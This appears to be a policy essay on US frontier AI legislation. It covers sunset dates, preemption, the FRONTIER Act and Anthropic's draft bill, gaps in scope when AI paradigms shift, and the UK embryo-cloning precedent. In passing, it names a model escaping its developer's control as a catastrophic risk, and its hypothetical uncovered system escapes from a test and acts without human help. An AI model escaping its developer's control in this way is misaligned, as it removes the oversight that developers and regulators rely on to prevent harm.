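The deadlines could still let restrictions on a dangerous model lapse by accident. A company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the company and the Secretary both take all the time allowed, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. After that, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another one against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. Congress could remove this risk by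 keeping an order in force briefly while the Secretary finishes the paperwork.

The procedure would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from sudden orders like the one in June, but it would also remove whatever freedom the government now has to improvise. Both effects would be permanent because the Act has no sunset.

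| Proposal | What ends | What stays | What returns if nobody acts | Who has to persuade Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ban on state AI laws, after 10 years | General law | States' power to regulate AI | Companies that want the ban to continue |
| Ball's draft, 2025 | Preemption, after 3 years | Federal transparency duties | States' power to add to those duties | Companies that want preemption to continue |
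| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Preemption, federal safety duties, audits and CAISI, after 3 years | Whistleblower protection, fraud penalties | State frontier laws in their old wording | Both sides, for different parts |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Individual emergency orders, after at most 45 or 90 days unless renewed | Safety duties and preemption | The company's use of its model | Anyone who wants a different law |

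### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

A new law can also be worse from the start than the law it would fall back to. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would also preempt some state laws.

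Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. The government would have to convince a court before it could block a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If that is right, safety advocates should want an end date on the bill's limits on blocking models, because the government would regain some of its present powers when they expired.

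Anthropic promised to change its draft bill and found the preemption wording "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft turned Anthropic's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a first draft can become the starting point for negotiation, so a weak one does damage even if its sponsor wants more. On 7 December, Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

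If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Members of the new Congress want tougher rules, which President Trump can veto. In the Cato Institute commentary *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light regulation that both Congress and Trump could accept.

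An end date is an obvious offer in such a negotiation, since neither side can know who will hold power when the law expires. A three-year law signed in mid-2027 would come up for renewal in mid-2030, under a president and a Congress elected in 2028. But 41 senators could probably block renewal whoever won. Negotiators therefore gain more by agreeing on the fallback in 2027 than by trying to predict the election.

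### A three-year ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a reason to doubt the promise, made by supporters of temporary preemption, that states will get their power back. In October 1998, Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. It wanted to protect a young industry while lawmakers worked out a longer-term policy.

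The ban expired on schedule in October 2001, and Congress restored it about five weeks later. It lapsed again in November 2003, this time for 13 months, and Congress made the next extension retroactive to cover the gap. In 2007 Congress extended the ban for seven more years. After several short extensions, it made the ban permanent in February 2016, more than 17 years after the ban began as a three-year pause.

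The law resembles Ball's preemption clause and the 2025 moratorium in that the companies it protected were well organized and wanted it to continue. Each renewal also gave them more reason to treat the ban as normal. The same could happen with a ban on state AI laws, especially if Congress could renew it without renewing any federal duties.

There are also reasons to expect a harder fight over AI. Few voters want to pay tax on their internet connection, whereas the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that blocking AI rules is unpopular. The 1998 law also let states that already taxed internet access keep doing so, and they lost that exemption only in 2020. The AI proposals would displace major laws in California, New York and Illinois, which together hold 95 of the 435 seats in the House. Still, the internet tax precedent shows that an expiry date in the statute is a weak guarantee that preemption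 will end, although one precedent can't show that temporary preemption always becomes permanent.

### Settling federal and state roles in stages

If Congress displaced state AI laws one narrow category at a time, as Charlie Bullock proposes, less would depend on a single date. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argued that dividing authority over AI between the states and the federal government is too complex a problem to solve "in a single stroke". He was writing as Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill at the last minute, without having published the text.

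He wants to avoid laws like the June draft, which would have displaced every state law aimed at model development at once and relied on its end date to limit the damage if that was a mistake. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to his approach because it preempts state law on roughly the three subjects where it creates federal duties. Congress could pass a law like it and leave states free to experiment with, for example, limits on how companies use their models internally. If one of those experiments worked, Congress could adopt it later.

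Going in stages would leave companies complying with different state laws for longer, and every step would need a new act of Congress, which failed twice in 2025 to pass a single preemption provision. Narrow categories would also have to be defined carefully. If Congress had preempted state rules about auditing but not about safety, a state law requiring developers to fix any flaw an auditor found could count as either.

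Congress could make each step safer by tying preemption to the duty that replaces the state rule. For example, the law could bar states from requiring audits only while a federal audit duty was in force. Illinois would keep its audits until the federal ones began, and could resume them if the federal duty expired. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have to support renewing the duty along with the preemption.

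## What goes uncovered when the way AI is built changes

If companies adopt a new way of building the most capable AI systems, a law may not cover those systems even if legislators meet every deadline. Suppose Congress enacts a three-year law on 1 January 2027 that uses California's definition of a frontier model. A year later, a company builds a system that learns mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds, not from a broad data set. Training takes 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the definition's threshold, and the finished system can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

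### Four kinds of gap

This system would immediately fall into a *scope gap*. The law would still be in force, but the system's training data and compute would both put it outside the law's definition. The company would need a safety framework if it had also trained an ordinary frontier model, but that framework might not have to mention the new system. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. A permanent law with the same definition would have the same gap, and it would have no end date to prompt legislators to close it.

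An *expiry gap* would open on 1 January 2030 if Congress hadn't renewed the law by then. It would be much wider than the scope gap, because the law would stop applying to developers of ordinary language models too. A permanent law would avoid this gap unless legislators repealed it or a court struck it down.

Preemption creates another gap when federal law blocks state laws without imposing matching duties. An expiring law leaves this gap if Congress renews the ban on state laws but lets the federal duties lapse. A permanent law leaves it if the ban covers more kinds of AI than the duties do, as the FRONTIER Act's does for incident reports. If the system in the example escaped from a test, neither California nor the federal government could use its frontier law to make the company report the escape.

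The bill's odd wording might give states more freedom over safety disclosures and audits. The bill preempts state rules on those subjects where they concern "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk from a frontier model. California could argue that the new system, however dangerous, poses no catastrophic risk in this legal sense, so the state may regulate it. The company could reply that Congress wrote "AI model" in that section because it wanted one national rule for all AI models.

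Finally, a regulator may lose staff when its mandate ends, because people who can evaluate frontier models can usually find well-paid work at the companies that build them. If a third of the evaluators left during a four-month lapse and the agency needed a year to replace them, enforcement would suffer long after Congress restored the law. The loss would do the most harm when the way AI is built is changing and officials have to learn how an unfamiliar system works. A permanent law protects staffing better, though a budget cut or hiring freeze could still reduce it.

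### How long a new system could stay uncovered

Suppose legislators rewrite a law every T months and a paradigm change is equally likely at any moment. The average wait until the next scheduled rewrite is T/2, or 18 months for a three-year cycle. But if legislators need L months to draft and pass a new definition, a change in the last L months of the cycle comes too late for that rewrite and has to wait for the next one. Companies then have C months before their duties begin. On average, a new kind of system stays uncovered for

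T/2 + L + C

months. Two recent laws suggest values for L and C. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

| Law | Time to pass (L) | Time until duties began (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from SB 1047's veto to SB 53's start in January 2026 | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |
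| EU, from the AI Act's proposal to its first duties on general-purpose models in August 2025 | 39 months | 12 months | 51 months |

At California's legislative pace, rewriting the rules every three years would leave a new kind of system uncovered for 33 months on average, and for as long as 51 months if it just missed a rewrite. The EU took more than three years to pass its Act, so a legislature that slow would have to start its second rewrite before finishing the first.

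Neither case is typical of a renewal. California's legislators were returning to a subject they had already debated, while the EU's were writing a far broader law for the first time. Amending an existing law can be faster. The EU adopted its 2026 changes less than eight months after the Commission proposed them. At that pace, the average gap would fall to about 26 months, plus any time companies got to comply.

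The EU also shows how long rules can take when a paradigm change arrives while legislators are already at work. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the first duties on general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

AI capabilities moved much faster than this in 2026. By June, when SB 53 was about five months old, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities called for more than transparency rules. Over a 33-month gap, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a quarter of its starting level at the slowest rate considered earlier, and to less than a five-hundredth at Anson Ho's best guess from February 2026. Leicht adds that a new method can raise capabilities almost overnight, as happened when developers trained models to follow instructions and later gave them more computing time to answer.

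Legislators can act before a law's end date, so 33 months is the average only if they wait for the schedule. Under a permanent law, they might start a rewrite at once and finish in 15 months, or they might never start. Regular expiry can prevent very long gaps in scope if the rewrites succeed, but it does little about the first year or two of a gap.

### Britain's definition of an embryo

The closest historical case is a British law on human embryos. After Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, was born in 1978, the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. After the committee reported, Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a license from a new regulator. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".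 Parliament didn't know at the time that a human embryo might be created without fertilization.

In 1996, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by *cell nuclear replacement*. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, and the egg developed into an embryo without being fertilized. If someone did the same with human cells, the result would be an embryo in ordinary language but perhaps not under the Act.

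The government's lawyers advised in 1997 that the Act covered cloned embryos, because courts would look to its purpose. But Baroness Knight, a critic of the government, later told the House of Lords that a former attorney general, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the regulator had warned that the law didn't cover cloned embryos, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), the official record of the debate.

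Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, took the question to court. On 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane ruled in his favor. The judge accepted that people would naturally call the product of cell nuclear replacement an embryo, and that the government had a "powerful case", but he read the definition literally. Under his ruling, anyone in Britain could create a cloned human embryo without a license, whether for research or to produce a child. The Act still fully protected embryos created by fertilization, and the regulator kept its powers over them.

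Ministers appealed but didn't wait for the result, partly because an Italian doctor was known to want to clone a baby. They introduced an emergency bill on 21 November. The Department of Health's explanatory notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), record that the Lords took it through every stage on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November. The bill became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

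The emergency Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created by any method except fertilization. Lord Hunt, the health minister in charge of the bill, said it avoided words such as "cloning" because people used them to mean different things and the science was changing quickly. Under the two laws together, a clinic needed a license to implant an embryo created by fertilization and could not implant any other kind, so the laws covered embryos made by any new laboratory technique.

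Acting so quickly had drawbacks. Baroness Knight complained that the Lords couldn't debate amendments, and that the bill would still let someone implant a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb. Research on cloned embryos also remained unregulated. Hunt admitted the bill was not comprehensive and promised further legislation if the government lost its appeal.

The government won the appeal on 18 January 2002, so the gap in research rules lasted 64 days. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court of Appeal was willing to strain the Act's wording if the words could bear that reading and Parliament's clear purpose plainly required it.

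The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same result for a different reason in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The judges held that the phrase about fertilization determined when an embryo gained protection, not how it had to be created. Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos outside the body. Lord Bingham warned that if courts read statutes too literally, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every contingency.

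Unlike the Act's general definition, its narrower ban on a particular technique could not accommodate the new science. The Act banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, a form of cloning that Parliament had foreseen. As *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* explains, Lord Bingham held that this ban didn't cover the Dolly technique, because no embryo exists until the egg has received its new nucleus.

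Parliament replaced the definition. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* extends the rules to all live human embryos, however scientists create them, and lets a minister widen the definition by regulation. The new wording took effect in October 2009, more than 12 years after Dolly's birth was announced.

Structures grown from stem cells have since tested that wording too. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they increasingly resemble early embryos but don't come from a fertilized egg, and that the regulator was treating them as outside the Act. When Jackson wrote, no minister had used the power to widen the definition. Using it would have put all this research under the full licensing regime, including the 14-day limit on growing embryos, because the Act has no lighter set of rules for new cases.

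Britain closed the 2001 gap quickly because its politicians overwhelmingly opposed cloning babies, and a government with a majority in the Commons could pass a law in days. In Congress, by contrast, no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could police themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Britain also acted before anyone had cloned a human being, whereas a new kind of AI system could be in wide use before legislators realized that the law didn't cover it.

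### Relying on general law and the courts

Fraud, negligence and criminal law would cover the system in the example from its first day, though they would mostly take effect after it had done some harm. In September, Trump similarly wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Britain also had general powers in 2001, when Baroness Knight asked why the home secretary couldn't keep the Italian doctor out of the country. Doing so might have stopped him, but it wouldn't have stopped a British clinic with the same plan.

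If the wording leaves them room, courts could also read an AI law according to its purpose, as the House of Lords did with the embryo Act. A judge might accept that experience in simulated worlds counts as a "broad data set", but could not rule that 4 × 10^25 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, uses the old advice to serve red wine at room temperature to illustrate the difficulty. The advice dates from a time when rooms were at about 15 to 16°C, so anyone who follows it in a modern room at 20 or 21°C serves the wine too warm. A sensible host will "recast" the advice as if it named the original temperature. A compute threshold also becomes a worse guide as conditions change, but a judge who changed the number would be making law.

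Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, which Jackson wrote after the 2003 judgment, warns that courts may stretch a statute's words so often that they can't stretch them any further, and Parliament has to rewrite it. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the anti-hacking law in 2021 suggests that American courts might stop sooner. Companies also can't know in advance how a court will read an unclear clause.

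Legislators can make this easier for judges by describing the result they want to prevent. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws, cites a Spanish law from before Dolly the sheep that banned creating identical human beings by cloning or "any other procedure". That law clearly covered the technique used to create Dolly, while it was uncertain whether many other older laws did.

### Emergency powers with the same blind spot

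An emergency power won't help against a new kind of system if the power depends on the definition that no longer works. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce couldn't restrict the system in the example, however imminent the danger. The bill does guard against some evasion. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers any model that a developer bound by the order later trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, even if that takes little compute. This would cover a distilled copy, but not a system another company built independently.

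The bill's ban on other federal restrictions also applies only to frontier models. The president could therefore still try to use export controls or other existing powers against the new system, but would have to improvise, because the bill's formal procedure wouldn't cover it.

Congress could instead let emergency orders reach any AI model that posed an imminent risk of the deaths or damage described in the bill. This would expose small companies to a drastic power, but the main safeguards would still apply, including court review and the 90-day limit on final orders.

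### Keeping the law in force and noticing the change

If Congress hadn't voted by the end date, a short automatic extension would keep the law in force and the regulator staffed for perhaps another six months. Suppose again that legislators renew a good law nine times out of ten. If the extension gave them a second, independent chance, the risk of a lapse at each renewal would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the law's chance of surviving five renewals would rise from 59 to 95 percent.

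Whoever blocked the first vote could often block the second. An extension would have carried the chemical-plant rules past the Senate's 2023 summer recess, for example, but Congress still hadn't restored them two years later. Unlimited extensions would turn the sunset into a review clause, so a statute should probably allow only one or two. Congress should also extend any preemption and the matching duties together. Extensions wouldn't close a scope gap, because they would keep the old definition in place.

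The 33-month estimate also assumed that legislators notice a paradigm change as soon as it happens. The news about Dolly was public, but AI companies can keep their methods secret. Leicht points out that outsiders sometimes learn of a research advance only when it is in a finished product. A *duty to notify* would require companies to tell the authorities about a system that falls outside the frontier definition but has the dangerous abilities the law is meant to address.

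The duty would need its own, broader definition, based on something other than a model's training compute. One option is a company's spending. Another is data center capacity. Caputo notes that President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, had a separate trigger for data centers with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a center could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, whatever kind of AI it was training. As in a two-stage test, a company that met either condition would then have to run a few specified safety tests on its most capable system of any design.

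Notification is a small burden, but it doesn't by itself make a system safer. It would give legislators an earlier start and help officials decide where to use an emergency power. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would probably have to create the duty to notify itself, because the bill limits state reporting rules.

### A permanent duty with an expiring definition

Lawmakers could also set only the definition of who must comply to expire after three years. The regulator would be permanent, and so would the duties to manage catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and report incidents. Lawmakers would have to reconsider the threshold of 10^26 operations without putting the whole law at risk. None of the federal proposals since 2025 works this way.

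How well this design works depends on what happens if legislators miss the date. If no definition applies, the duties apply to nobody, much as the Voting Rights Act's approval requirement applied almost nowhere after the Supreme Court struck down its coverage formula. If the old definition continues, missing the date has no consequences. I think a broader default definition would work better, such as any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI in the past year, whatever its methods. Companies that found this too broad would have a reason to help write a precise replacement, and they have more influence over legislators than the people a gap in coverage would endanger.

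People who fear overregulation could fairly object that legislators might leave the broad default in place permanently. Congress could soften the default by giving newly covered companies only light duties, such as notification and incident reporting, while developers under the old definition kept their existing ones. Outdated duties still wouldn't expire automatically, and automatic expiry is much of what these critics want from a sunset. But Britain's experience with stem-cell embryo models suggests that officials may hesitate to widen a definition if they can apply only the full set of rules.

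An expiring definition can still miss a system that appears just after a rewrite. To shorten that gap, the statute could make the definition expire early, six months after the agency confirms that a dangerous system falls outside it. Legislators would have those six months to write a new definition before the default took over. The company in the example would then have at least light duties by about the end of that period, if it met the spending test. But the agency would first have to learn about the system, and a company might keep a dangerous system secret.
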